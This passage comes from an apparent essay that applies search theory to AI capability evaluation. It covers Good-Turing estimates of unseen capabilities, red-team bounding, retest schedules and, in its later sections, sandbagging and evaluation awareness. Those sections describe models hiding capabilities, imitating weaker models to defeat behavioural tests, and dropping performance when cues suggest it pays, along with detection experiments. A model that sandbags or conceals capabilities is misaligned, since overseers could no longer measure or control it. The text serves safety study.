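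The evaluator seems to lack this kind of estimate of the unseen, one that comes from the data, but Böhme attaches two conditions to it. The estimate covers only inputs that the fuzzer can generate, just as a net does not catch species smaller than its mesh. The probability of each path must also not change much during the campaign.

Repeated sampling from one prompt meets both conditions. Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, asked language models 30,000 times to name 20 mathematical theorems, counted how often each theorem came up, and used a refined version of the Good-Turing method to estimate how many more each model would eventually name. To check the method, they used half, a third or a quarter of the answers to predict how many new theorems the rest would contain. The predictions were close, but they covered at most three times as many answers as they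 were based on, whereas the published totals extrapolate to 100 times as many answers as were collected.

The totals also depend on the prompt and the sampling temperature. They rose when the instructions were clearer, when the prompt asked for more theorems per answer, and when a higher temperature made the answers more varied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named 120 theorems, for an estimated total of 201, while the estimate for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters was 1,331. It's hard to believe that the small model knows over six times as many theorems. The estimates more plausibly measure how varied each model's answers to this prompt are, so we can infer little from them about what a different prompt would bring out.

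An evaluator can also treat prompts as random draws if they come from a fixed source, such as an automatic generator with fixed settings or a log of real requests. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimator to conditions that have occurred, but too rarely for a reliable judgement. This extension would suit an evaluator who needs many attempts under each condition to measure a success rate.

Researchers look for new elicitation methods by trying promising ideas first, copying what works and building on it, so the methods they find are not random draws from a fixed source. Some fuzzers work similarly, keeping inputs that reached new paths and varying them further. Ten minutes into Böhme's trial, the fuzzer had run 70.5% of the program's statements, and the forecast for five minutes later was 71.7%. The true figure was 83.3%, because the fuzzer's discoveries had changed which inputs it tried.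 Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that the standard estimators substantially underestimate the risk for such fuzzers. An engineer who relies on those estimators may have to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of risk they think they have already reached.

The error can also go the other way when discoveries come in groups. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe a program in which the hundredth run enters a long branch for the first time. The number of program elements seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing that by 100 runs gives an estimate of 10.21, which is impossible for a probability. They instead count the runs that contain at least one such element, which gives 3 in 100. Elicitation methods come in groups too. Having models reason step by step led to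 dozens of variants, and counting each as a separate discovery would make the supply of new ideas look larger than it was.

Even if methods were random draws, there are too few of them to give a reliable estimate. Suppose an evaluator tries 12 methods on a model, each reveals one hidden capability, and three of those capabilities turn up only once. The estimated chance that the next method reveals something new is 3/12, or 0.25. Böhme cites a proof that the estimator's mean squared error is below 1/n. With 12 draws, that bound allows a typical error of up to 0.29, which is larger than the estimate. If no method has revealed anything, there is nothing to count. Böhme avoids this by counting harmless paths, which are plentiful, but there is no agreed way to sort a model's behaviour into kinds that could be counted in the same way.

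### A red team that outdoes the attackers

An evaluator may not need a complete list. If the danger comes from people misusing the model, the list only has to contain the methods those people would find. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls this human-bounding elicitation. The developer hires a red team, a group that tests the model by attacking it, to stand in for the people the developer is worried about. If the red team is at least as capable as those people, its best result is an upper bound on what they could achieve. For example, a red team of 100 full-time contractors could stand in for lone-wolf terrorists, who are probably fewer and less skilled.

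In the worked example, suppose the attackers could find only a fifth of the unlisted quarter, or 5% of the total weight. After unlimited effort on the listed methods, the probability that the model has the capability *and* the attackers can elicit it is 0.015 / 0.775, or 1.9%. The remaining 7.7% no longer counts, because it belongs to methods beyond the attackers' reach. Someone still has to estimate the 5%, but comparing two groups' staff, skills and time is much easier than guessing how many methods nobody has thought of.

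The comparison becomes difficult when attackers can use other people's ideas. If each person has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding a method, 100 contractors have a 0.1% chance of finding it, while a million curious users will almost certainly find it. If one of those users posts the method online, a terrorist can use it without having to discover it. Contractors try many more ideas than casual users do, but each contractor would have to match 10,000 users for the group to have the same chance of finding the method.

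Redwood Research answers that the red team can read the same posts and so stays ahead of the terrorists. This works only once the method is public and if the developer can still act on it. Redwood Research concedes that a developer probably cannot find a stand-in for the whole machine learning research community. It therefore limits the argument to deployments where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, and recommends repeating the tests as methods improve. A developer can respond to a bad result if it keeps the model on its own servers, but it cannot withdraw published weights.

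### When one strong method covers many weaker ones

Evaluators can also do without a complete list if a listed method would reveal whatever the missing methods would. Many of the missing methods may be prompts that nobody has written. Suppose fine-tuning reveals four fifths of the capabilities that unlisted methods would reveal. Thorough fine-tuning then reduces the uncovered weight from 25% to 5%, and the lowest possible residual probability from 0.097 to 0.021 (0.015 / 0.715).

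Wu and colleagues' work supports the idea that structure can replace exhaustive testing. Their impossibility result does not hold for models that compute a parity function, which reports whether the number of 1s among certain chosen bits is odd or even. Two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a model that computes the wrong one cannot have its errors confined to a small block of inputs, and it passes 20 random tests with a probability of about one in a million. Wu and colleagues conclude that finite tests can certify a capability only if some structure links the tested cases to the untested ones.

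Language models have some structure of this kind. When Greenblatt and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one subject area, they usually unlocked other areas too, even though those had different passwords. But this pattern comes from a few experiments, and nobody has proved it for language models in general. Redwood Research gives several reasons why fine-tuning could miss what another method would find. A model may do best with strategies that no human would demonstrate. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as people did, so training them to imitate people might make them worse. Fine-tuning may also need more examples than the evaluator has, or fail to teach skills that a model picks up only from what it reads while working.

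GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 also suggest that changing a model, for example by fine-tuning it, does not necessarily elicit every capability that changing its input would. The Standard harness discarded the model's reasoning between moves. Fine-tuning might have taught Astra to take better notes, but it could not have restored the discarded reasoning.

Evaluators can use models with known hidden capabilities to measure how far one method covers another. For each method, including any added to the list later, they can record what it reveals and check whether fine-tuning alone would have revealed it too. If fine-tuning had already found everything that ten successive new methods revealed, evaluators would have good reason to put less weight on the methods still missing. Even then, the 95% upper bound on the share of new methods that reveal something fine-tuning misses would be 26%,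 and the next method might differ in kind from the first ten.

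## Capabilities can appear after the search has ended

After an evaluator finishes testing a model, people keep inventing elicitation methods, and developers keep training the model and giving it new tools. A negative result can therefore be correct on the day of the test and misleading a year later. Searchers at sea face this problem too, because rafts drift and the people on them may die. Search theory can account for both changes if the searcher knows in advance what law they follow.

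### Targets that drift and targets that die

The prior for a wreck is a single map, but Stone explains in *Optimal Bayesian Search for Moving Targets* that the prior for a moving target is a stochastic process, which gives the probability of each location at each moment. In the early 1970s, Richardson developed a way for the U.S. Coast Guard to build such a prior by simulating many drift paths from estimates of wind and current. After a failed search, the program updated the probabilities and extended the simulated paths to the time of the next search.

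Planning a search for a drifting raft is harder than for a wreck, because Monday's search affects what is worth doing on Tuesday. Scott Brown's *Optimal Search for a Moving Target in Discrete Time and Space* breaks the problem into stationary ones. It shows that a plan has the best overall chance of success if and only if each day's search is the best one for a stationary target on a particular probability map. Each cell's probability on that map is the chance that the target is there that day and that the searches on all other days miss it. Later days count too, because Monday's search adds little on a path where Tuesday's would probably find the raft anyway.

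Because the planner doesn't know the later searches at the outset, they improve each day's search in order, then return to the first day and repeat. Brown proved that this converges on the best plan, and a few passes usually come close. Stone, Royset and Washburn collected this and later work in their 2016 book *Optimal Search for Moving Targets*.

All of this requires a law of motion for the target. Iida, Hohzaki and Inada (1998), in *Optimal Survivor Search for a Target with Conditionally Deterministic Motion*, assume that the searcher knows the probability of every drift path. *On the true detection probability of the uniformly optimal search plan* (2023) points out that the law is as subjective as the prior for a stationary object. At sea, however, measurements of wind and current constrain that judgement.

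Search theory also covers targets that can die. *Optimal Search for an Object with a Random Lifetime* (Nakai, 1982) was motivated by searches for lost mountaineers. The searcher is rewarded only for finding the climber alive, and survival depends on where the climber is. In one example, the climber is in one of three places with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the average survival times there are 10, 3.3 and 2 hours. A search that ignored survival would begin with the places in that order, but the best plan begins with them in reverse because the climber would die sooner in the less likely places. The same equations describe an object that lasts forever but becomes less valuable to find as time passes. An evaluator with a release date has this problem, since a capability found on the last day leaves no time to build safeguards.

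Iida and colleagues model a search for survivors who drift and may die, in which the rescuers are also in danger. The rescuers decide when to stop by the same kind of rule as people searching for a wreck, except that only finding someone alive has any value. Because survivors die, the case for searching weakens over time. The case for searching a model again strengthens over time, because new capabilities may have appeared since the last search.

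### Three ways for a clean result to go out of date

The word "moving" covers three different changes to an AI model, and they do not all mean that the evaluator was wrong.

| What changes | Example | The original finding that the capability was absent |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The developer trains the model further | True of the old weights, but does not cover the new ones |
| The conditions around fixed weights | A new tool, a better scaffold, a larger budget | True if it covered only the old conditions; it has expired |
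| The methods people know | Someone publishes a prompt that works | False if it covered all prompts; true but expired if it covered only what users knew how to do |

Larger budgets are less clear-cut than the table suggests. An evaluator might test with 2 million tokens and report that "the model can't do this" when 50 million would have been enough. That report is false from the start, because anyone could have bought the extra tokens that day. A report that specifies the 2-million-token budget stays true, but it becomes less useful as users start using larger budgets. A tool that nobody had built at the time of the test is different, because no search that day could have used it.

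Evaluators who keep the old weights can often find out which kind of error they made. If a newly published prompt works on the archived model with the tools available during the original search, the capability was latent all along and the search missed it. That miss also casts doubt on clean results that the same methods gave for other models. If the capability appears only with a tool built later, the search did not miss it, but the evaluators have learned something about how fast new capabilities arrive, which should affect when they test again.

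A scaffold can also change without anyone deciding to change it, because some agents write tools for themselves and keep them. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) recommends monitoring whether the scaffold is expanding itself, not only whether the weights have changed. It proposes an experiment that holds the model fixed and adds help in steps. The model starts with no tools, then gets the ability to run tests, then code search, and finally the ability to write tools and keep them for later rounds. The question is whether each step lets the model solve tasks it could not solve before, or only lets it solve the same tasks sooner. An earlier finding that the model lacks a capability would be wrong for the new scaffold only in the first case.

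### How large the later gains are

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to measure how much a model can be improved after its main training run. Because benchmarks use different scales, it expressed each improvement as an equivalent increase in training compute. If a model trained with compute C performs as well with the improvement as a model trained with compute C′ does without it, the compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

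Most of the surveyed techniques had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. In one case, a model with 6 billion parameters wrote 100 solutions to each mathematics problem, and a second model picked the best one. This outperformed a model with 175 billion parameters, a gain of more than 26. Fine-tuning for such techniques typically took less than 1% of the compute used in the original training, although running the technique in this example took about 200 times as much compute per problem.

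Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. For one combination of techniques on a mathematics benchmark, their method gave a gain equivalent to 1,200,000 times more training compute. They call some of these figures implausibly high and suggest that their formula did not capture how performance grows with compute. A high figure can also mean that more training would hardly have helped on that benchmark. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites gains equivalent to between five and twenty times more training compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, a summary of the 2023 study, gives the same range, so AISI's figure is probably not a second measurement.

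These estimates come from models several generations old. McFadyen and colleagues directly measured how much individual recent models improve with a larger token budget. The table shows the average gain for six models when the budget grew from the most that published evaluations typically allow to a much higher limit, or in two cases a slightly higher one.

| Benchmark | Typical budget | Larger budget | Gain in percentage points |
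|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (work in a computer terminal) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and varied greatly between models. The gains on the two software benchmarks were small because the typical budgets were already high. AISI reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on TerminalBench by about 25%, and most of that gain came before the typical limit. HealthBench is the real exception, since increasing the budget more than 600-fold barely improved performance.

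Hacking tasks are a greater worry. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, all ten models tested on a set of 71 such tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports gains of up to 59% on simulated company and industrial networks when the budget rose from 10 million to 100 million tokens, with no particular technical skill needed from the operator. An average run with the 50-million-token limit cost about $10, so the cost would have stopped few attackers.

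Most of these gains were available on the day the models came out, but an evaluator who stopped at a typical budget missed them. As tokens get cheaper, users who spend a fixed amount of money can also get such gains gradually after release. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. It gives the hypothetical example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points for each of the 4.6 doublings. If the price of tokens halved in a year, a user of this model who spent the same amount of money would gain about 5 points, although neither the model nor the user's methods had changed.

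The same relationship also limits the danger, since every further 5 points would take twice as much computation as the last. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* similarly reports that, across several benchmarks, more computation at the time of use has diminishing returns and training compute still limits what a model can do.

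Better scaffolds can produce sudden gains. Changing two settings nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, for instance. Old models may also benefit when stronger ones appear. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a stronger model builds a scaffold for a weaker one whose weights stay fixed. The stronger model writes a first version, tests it on sample problems, analyses the failures and revises it until the scores stop rising. If this works well, the release of a new model is a reason to retest older models, including those from other companies.

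### From a stopping time to an interval between searches

In the worked example, an evaluator whose potential loss L is 60 times the cost of a unit of effort stops after about 6.1 units, with a residual probability of 0.05. Now let the capability, if it isn't available yet, have a 3% chance of becoming available in each later month, for whatever reason. Like the other numbers in the example, this one is invented. With a residual probability r and a monthly chance a, the probability that the capability is available t months after the search is

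1 − (1 − r)(1 − a)^t.

With r = 0.05 and a = 0.03, this is 0.13 after three months, 0.21 after six and 0.34 after a year. The quality of the original search hardly affects the last figure. Halving the residual probability to 0.025 would lower it only to 0.32, and a perfect search would lower it to 0.31. After a year, almost all of the risk comes from changes since the search.

The evaluator therefore has to decide when to search again. If the probability must stay below 0.10, the result lasts for

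ln(0.90 / 0.95) / ln(0.97) = 1.8 months.

With a monthly chance of 1%, it would last for 5.4 months.

This is a simple case of search for a moving target. *A Two-Cell Model of Search for a Moving Target* considers an object that moves between two cells at known, constant rates. For a latent capability, the searcher can't reach one of the cells, because no method can yet elicit the capability, and the object can only move from that cell to the other. A searcher who could save up effort and only needed to find the capability by a deadline would do all the searching on the last day, because one search would then cover everything that had crossed over. That would be a bad plan for an evaluator, because people could misuse the capability before then.

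Engineers who inspect equipment have a more suitable goal. Nakagawa (1980) considers a standby electric generator, which can break down without anyone noticing until they need it. The solution is to check the generator often enough to keep the probability of an unnoticed failure below a ceiling, as in the calculation above. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* instead balances the cost of checking against the loss from unnoticed failures.

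When this loss grows steadily with time, the trade-off has a simple approximate solution. Let each test cost k, and let each month in which the capability is available without the evaluator's knowledge cost ℓ. With tests every T months, an arrival goes unnoticed for T/2 months on average, so the cost per month is about

k/T + aℓT/2.

This is smallest when T = √(2k / aℓ). With the 6.1-unit search, a monthly loss of 20 units and a 3% chance of arrival, the evaluator should test every 4.5 months. Because of the square root, the interval depends only weakly on a. If the true chance of arrival were a quarter as large, the best interval would only double.

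Nobody knows a, the monthly chance that a model gains the capability. *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements* tried to predict such gains, but concluded that current data is insufficient and researchers need to run experiments. Evaluators could collect records by re-testing old models. If they followed 20 models for a year and none gained the capability, they would have 240 months without an arrival, and the 3/n rule would give an upper bound of 1.25% a month. But one published method can affect all 20 models at once, so the months are not independent and the true upper bound is higher. *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* includes a schedule that minimises the worst-case cost when the probability of failure is unknown.

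It is also unrealistic to assume that a new capability is equally likely to appear in any month, since capabilities are more likely to appear when someone publishes a method, releases a tool or updates a model. Evaluators can see many of these events, whereas a generator usually fails without warning. Evaluators can test on a regular schedule to catch the effects of gradual changes, such as falling prices, and test again after each important release.

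Repeating the test keeps the probability down only if the new test can find a capability that has appeared since the last one. In the most favourable case, each 6.1-unit search is as likely to find a capability as the first was, whatever earlier searches missed. With a test every three months, the probability then settles into a cycle, rising to about 0.10 before each test and falling to about 0.013 after it.

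In a less favourable case, repeated tests never find what the first search missed, and a quarter of new arrivals, or 0.75% a month, come through methods that the evaluator doesn't use. Even if every test found all the other arrivals, the probability would reach

1 − 0.95 × 0.9925^12 = 0.13

after a year. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* works out the best schedule for inspections that can miss a failure, but no schedule can lower this figure unless the evaluator also adds new methods before each test.

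### A series of fixed deployments

Redwood Research proposes handling a deployment that keeps changing by either forecasting how capabilities will improve or monitoring them. To monitor them, the developer defines a fixed deployment that is at least as dangerous as current conditions and runs the full evaluation on it. When scaffolds or training methods have advanced, the developer defines a new fixed deployment and evaluates again.

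Like Brown's method, this replaces a moving problem with a series of stationary ones. But Brown's planner can work out the whole series in advance, because the law of motion connects Monday's map to Tuesday's. A developer has no such law, so before each test they have to check what has changed. Between tests, the result holds only if the fixed deployment stays more dangerous than the real one.

The developer therefore has to leave some margin. Davidson and colleagues call this a safety buffer and argue that protective measures should start below the level of capability that causes concern, because test results are a lower bound on what a model can do. In 2023, Anthropic counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and a threshold as reached if the model passed half of the tasks. Evaluators can also build a buffer into the test conditions, for example by testing with twice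 the current token budget if they expect users' budgets to double before the next test. Leaving a margin for a method that nobody has thought of is much harder.

AISI suggests that elicitation experiments could serve as forecasts. If an expert with plenty of time can already get a result out of a model, less skilled users may be able to do so later. The gap between what the best team and ordinary users achieve would then be a rough guide to how much more ordinary users could achieve. AISI describes this approach only as promising, and the experiments can't show what will become possible with tools that don't exist yet.

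Developers can also watch how customers use the model. Davidson and colleagues think that a developer who monitors inputs and outputs and can restrict features when someone builds a risky enhancement may need a smaller buffer and less exhaustive testing. Monitoring extends the search for as long as customers use the model, but it finds a capability only after someone has started to use it.

Developers' own policies contain some of these ideas. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the early versions of Anthropic's policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each would require. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced them in February. Under the new version, according to the summary *Responsible scaling policy v3*, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' safety profiles and the overall level of risk. Outside experts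 review the reports in certain circumstances. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July 8, keeps both the reports and the external review.

If a capability has a 3% chance of appearing each month, a residual probability of 0.05 would rise to between 0.13 and 0.21 by the next report. A report on overall risk serves as a new search only if the developer carries out new elicitation for it.

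*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded developers' policies partly on how they allow for improvements after training. One policy, which uses Google DeepMind's term "CCL" (critical capability level) for its danger thresholds, scored 25% on this item. The policy mentions a safety buffer and lists later capability improvements as a possible factor in tests of safeguards. The reviewers wanted to know which enhancements the evaluators had used and what forecasts, if any, had shown that the buffer was wide enough. They also warned that reasoning models make the problem worse, because users can often improve them just by paying for more computation.

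### When the weights are public

The kind of re-testing that Redwood Research proposes protects people only while the developer can still act on the result, before someone publishes or steals the weights. Discovering a capability after that may still help warn the people who defend hospitals or power grids, but it prevents much less harm.

The search before publication therefore has to cover every capability that will appear later. With a residual probability of 0.05 and a 3% chance each month that the capability becomes available, the probability that it is available reaches 0.54 after two years and 0.85 after five. The monthly chance is probably higher for public weights because anyone can fine-tune them, and Davidson and colleagues note that fine-tuning is cheap enough for a wide range of people to do.

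Five years may be too long to consider. Just as Nakai's climbers can die over time, a capability can stop being dangerous if defenders fix the weaknesses it exploits. An attacker may also have no reason to improve an old public model if a better one is available, although the better model's release doesn't make anyone safer. These are reasons to stop counting capabilities that appear after some date, but a developer would need evidence for that date.

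If the probability starts at 0.05, keeping it below 0.10 for five years requires a monthly chance of arrival below 0.09%. By the 3/n rule, showing this would take about 3,300 months without an arrival, or 55 models followed for five years each. This also assumes that the months are independent and that future methods arrive no faster than past ones.

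## The model being searched can affect what the search finds

A language model, unlike a wreck, takes part in the search because it writes every output that the evaluator reads. Whatever shapes those outputs therefore also shapes the result. Some of these influences involve no strategy, while others depend on the model recognising that it is being tested.

### Refusals, imitation and habit

The simplest way a model can affect the search is by refusing requests. If it refuses nine in ten, 300 requests produce only about 30 real attempts. If all 30 fail, the upper bound on the success rate is 9.5%, compared with 1% after 300 failed attempts. Evaluators can at least count refusals, and they often avoid refusals by testing a "helpful-only" version of the model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request.

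A model can also influence the search in ways that give the evaluator nothing to count. It may comply with a dangerous request but do the work badly because its training has made it averse to harm. Redwood Research points out that a model may also imitate people. If asked to do something no human can do, such as control its own internal activity, it might write what a person would reply instead of working out what it can do. And if a model starts every attempt with the same unsuccessful approach, the evaluator never sees the output that would have worked.

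Redwood Research sorts such behaviours by whether helpful-only training would remove them. It calls underperformance "unconcentrated" if the model would also underperform during that training. Aversion to harm is probably unconcentrated, because a developer can train it away by including some dangerous tasks. Concentrated underperformance is confined to a few tasks, perhaps only the capability test itself, so helpful-only training may never correct it.

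### When a model recognises a test

The main worry about concentrated underperformance is sandbagging, in which a model strategically does worse on an evaluation than it could. This usually requires the model to recognise that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025), a study led by AISI, cites evidence that leading models already have many of the necessary abilities, including noticing signs of an evaluation, behaving differently during one, and lowering their performance to roughly that of a weaker system.

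In an experiment by Tice and colleagues, a cue strongly affected how well a model performed. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) reports that they told Mistral Large to do its best, but also let it find a developer's note that gave it an incentive to do badly. The model did badly, but returned to full performance when they deleted a phrase saying that someone was monitoring its answers. This result comes from one model in an artificial setting, and the experiment did not establish what motivated the model.

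Sandbagging can start with the people who train a model, as well as with the model's own aims. Taylor and colleagues note that a developer could cause it by accident, for example by training a model to stop refusing in a way that only replaces open refusals with hidden underperformance. Someone who wants a dangerous model to pass its tests could also train it to sandbag. The evaluator sees a low score in all these cases.

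Redwood Research argues that if a model sandbags on many tasks, developers trying to improve it will probably train the underperformance away. It also argues that if the model sandbags on only a few, its scores may look odd, since models usually do better on easy problems than on hard ones and often improve smoothly from one generation to the next. But evaluators can only notice odd scores if they know roughly what to expect, and for unfamiliar capabilities they often don't. Redwood Research thought that the models of the time could barely reason about deception in this way, which is less reassuring now that models are far more capable.

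### Searching for someone who hides

Search theory includes search games, in which the target does not want to be found. A hider chooses a place and a searcher chooses an order in which to look. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin (2023) describe the standard version in *Optimal Pure Strategies for a Discrete Search Game*. Looking in place i takes time t_i and finds the hider, if present, with probability q_i. The searcher wants to minimise the expected time to find the hider, and the hider wants to maximise it.

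Suppose a smuggler can hide a package in a ship's cabin or its hold. Customs officers need one hour to search the cabin and three to search the hold, and they always find the package if they search the right place.

| | Officers start with the cabin | Officers start with the hold |
|---|---|---|
| Package in the cabin | 1 hour | 4 hours |
| Package in the hold | 4 hours | 3 hours |

If the package were equally likely to be in either place, the officers should start with the cabin, and the search would take 2.5 hours on average. A smuggler who knows they always start with the cabin will use the hold, and the search will take four hours. Always starting with the hold is no better, because the smuggler will then use the cabin.

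The officers do better by choosing at random where to start. If they start with the cabin with probability x, the expected search time is 4 − 3x hours for a package in the cabin and 3 + x hours for one in the hold. These are equal when x = 1/4, and the search then takes 3.25 hours on average, wherever the package is. The smuggler can guarantee the same average by using the cabin a quarter of the time. So the officers should usually start with the hold, which takes longer to search, although someone looking for a lost package would start with the cabin.

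The solution is harder to compute when there are more places and searches can overlook the target. *Computing Optimal Strategies for a Search Game in Discrete Locations* (2023) notes that the searcher's best reply is simple once the hider's probabilities are fixed, because the problem is then an ordinary search with a known prior. *A review of minimum cost box searching games* (2025) adds that with n places the searcher never needs to randomise among more than n sequences. Bui, Lidbetter and Lin show that a single fixed sequence is enough in some games.

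An evaluator who can divide effort smoothly doesn't need to randomise either. In the worked example, the best plan gave fine-tuning only 0.23 of a unit, out of two. If only fine-tuning would reveal the capability, that plan misses it 80% of the time, and the residual probability after a failure is 0.255. An equal split of two thirds of a unit per method misses the capability 51% of the time whichever method would reveal it, for a residual probability of 0.180. If the original weights were right, the equal split is only slightly worse than the best plan, which would have reached 0.170.

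An equal split is a useful safeguard for evaluators who distrust the weights they gave each method, whether or not the model is hiding anything. But it works only for short lists. Splitting two units of search effort equally over 100 methods leaves a residual probability of 0.296, barely below the initial 0.30. The result also depends on how the evaluator divides the methods into list entries, just as the prior did.

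The rest of the game applies less well to models. A smuggler has to choose where to put the package. A model doesn't choose which elicitation method will reveal its capability, but it may be able to lower the detection rate of several methods at once, which no hider in these games can do. The games also assume that the hider's interests are exactly opposed to the searcher's. A model might be averse to harm, follow an incentive that someone left in its prompt, or have no aim that bears on the test. Evaluators can't specify the payoffs without knowing which of these is true.

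### What tests of behaviour cannot settle

Two theory papers from 2026 examine what an evaluator can establish in the worst case. Mahran starts from the principle that evaluators can judge only what they can tell apart. In one example, a judge marks worked solutions by reading only the final digit, so the judge can't distinguish a valid solution from a flawed one that reaches the same answer. A model that notices the flaws can reply exactly as if it didn't, and the judge will see no difference. By contrast, a model that misreads 8 as 3 has to treat a solution ending in 8 like one ending in 3, so it will get at least one wrong if the judge tests both.

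Passing a test shows that a model can discriminate at least as well as the test requires. Failing shows that it lacks this ability only if the model is cooperating, because a model can ignore distinctions that it is able to draw.

Mahran also proves that if a model can distinguish everything a weaker model can, it can in principle behave exactly like the weaker one. No behavioural test can then tell the two apart, however skilled the evaluator. A safety argument that relies only on such tests to show that a model lacks an ability therefore depends on the assumption that the model cooperated.

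Asking the model whether it sees a difference does not help, because a model that sees one can deny it and behave as if it did not, and no test of its behaviour will refute the denial. A test can expose the opposite false claim, that the model sees a difference when it does not.

These proofs concern discrimination, which a task may require but which does not guarantee competence. A program that copies its input distinguishes every input from every other but can do nothing useful with them. The proofs also show only that perfect imitation is possible. To achieve it, a real model would have to work out how the weaker model responds to each question, and Mahran does not claim that any model will. But a flaw in the imitation would show only that the model differs from the weaker one, not that it is concealing something.

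Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, considers a model that behaves dangerously only on certain inputs, which are rare in tests and common in real use. Let ε be their share of the test questions, δ their share of real requests, L the extra harm they cause on a scale from 0 to 1, and m the number of test questions, which the evaluator draws at random. For any way of estimating the harm in real use, the average error is at least

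(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

for either this model or a safe one that behaves identically on all other inputs. If such inputs make up one test question in 1,000 and half of real requests, and L is 1, then after 100 questions the average error is at least 0.11 for one of the two models. An evaluator needs about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of encountering a single dangerous input.

Srivastava constructs models for which choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help the evaluator, because every new question is equally likely to hit a dangerous input. This result is limited because dangerous inputs in the construction are on average as rare in real use as in tests, so with the same numbers the guaranteed error is only about 0.0002. To keep a large gap between tests and real use, Srivastava has to assume that someone in the real world has a secret key to the dangerous inputs and that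 the evaluator does not. That assumption fits a deliberate backdoor better than a model that happens to recognise tests.

Srivastava says that these are worst-case models and that typical trained models may not resemble them. The same caution applies to Wu and colleagues' theorem about a hidden block of inputs. Such results rule out a guarantee, but they don't establish how likely concealment is.

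The worked example shows what even a modest probability of concealment does. Assume that in a tenth of the cases in which the capability is present, the model conceals it so well that no behavioural test detects it, even after the example's fine-tuning. The best split of two units then leaves a residual probability of 0.185 instead of 0.170. With unlimited effort the residual probability falls only to

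0.30 × 0.1 / (0.30 × 0.1 + 0.70) = 0.03 / 0.73 = 0.041.

When the loss averted was 100 times the cost of a unit of effort, the evaluator originally stopped at a residual probability of 0.03. Now the evaluator stops after 7.2 units of effort, at a residual probability of 0.070, more than half of which is due to concealment.

Giving a tenth of the weight to unlisted methods produced the same floor of 0.041. A new prompt or scaffold could lower that floor, but by assumption none would help here, so the evaluator has to look inside the model or change it in some other way.

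### An experiment in detecting sandbagging

Taylor and colleagues tested how well people can detect sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two of which performed worse on some tasks than they could. A blue team then had 160 person-hours to identify those two by reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining internal activity. In a further phase of 80 person-hours, it could also train the models. To win, the blue team had to assign a probability of sandbagging of at least 90% to each sandbagging model and at most 50% to each of the others.

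| Model | Sandbagging? | Blue team's probability without training | With training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Yes, on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Yes, on hacking tasks only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | No | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | No | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | No | 95% | 95% |

Without training, the blue team classified one of the five models correctly. It accused all three innocent models and declared only Cedar fit to deploy. With training, it classified two correctly. The scoring rule probably pushed the stated probabilities towards the extremes, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge. One team working on five models also can't establish an error rate.

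Still, the mistakes are informative. The red team had given the innocent models harmless quirks, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. Yew was a small model the blue team already knew to be safe, plus extra layers that did nothing. The blue team expected a more capable model and mistook Yew's weakness for deception, for instance when Yew repeated commands that had already failed. An AI agent that analysed transcripts found Baobab's accuracy of 49.9% suspicious partly because it was so close to 50%.

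Mahran's theory predicts errors in this direction. It holds that a detector that treats failure as a sign of concealment will flag models that are actually weak and miss a model that perfectly imitates its evaluator's level. The blue team used other methods but also mistook weakness for concealment. In an easier trial game, where the red team made only a minimal effort, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and flagged no others.

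The blue team used probes, simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity. The probes gave raised scores for Cedar on many tasks, but the blue team didn't trust the scores enough to act on them, and the probes did not work on Oak. Srivastava argues that a probe of known accuracy gets around the limits on behavioural tests, but the blue team had no reliable way to measure its probes' accuracy.

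Another approach is to add random noise to a model's weights, which may disrupt the underperformance before the noise damages the capability. Mahran reports that when Tice and colleagues instructed models to underperform, noise significantly raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark. Taylor and colleagues tried a version of this after their game, on models that had learned to underperform through training. The best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the score without it on tasks where a model was sandbagging, and 1.04 times on other tasks. The difference between these ratios is too small for reliable detection.

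### Training the underperformance away

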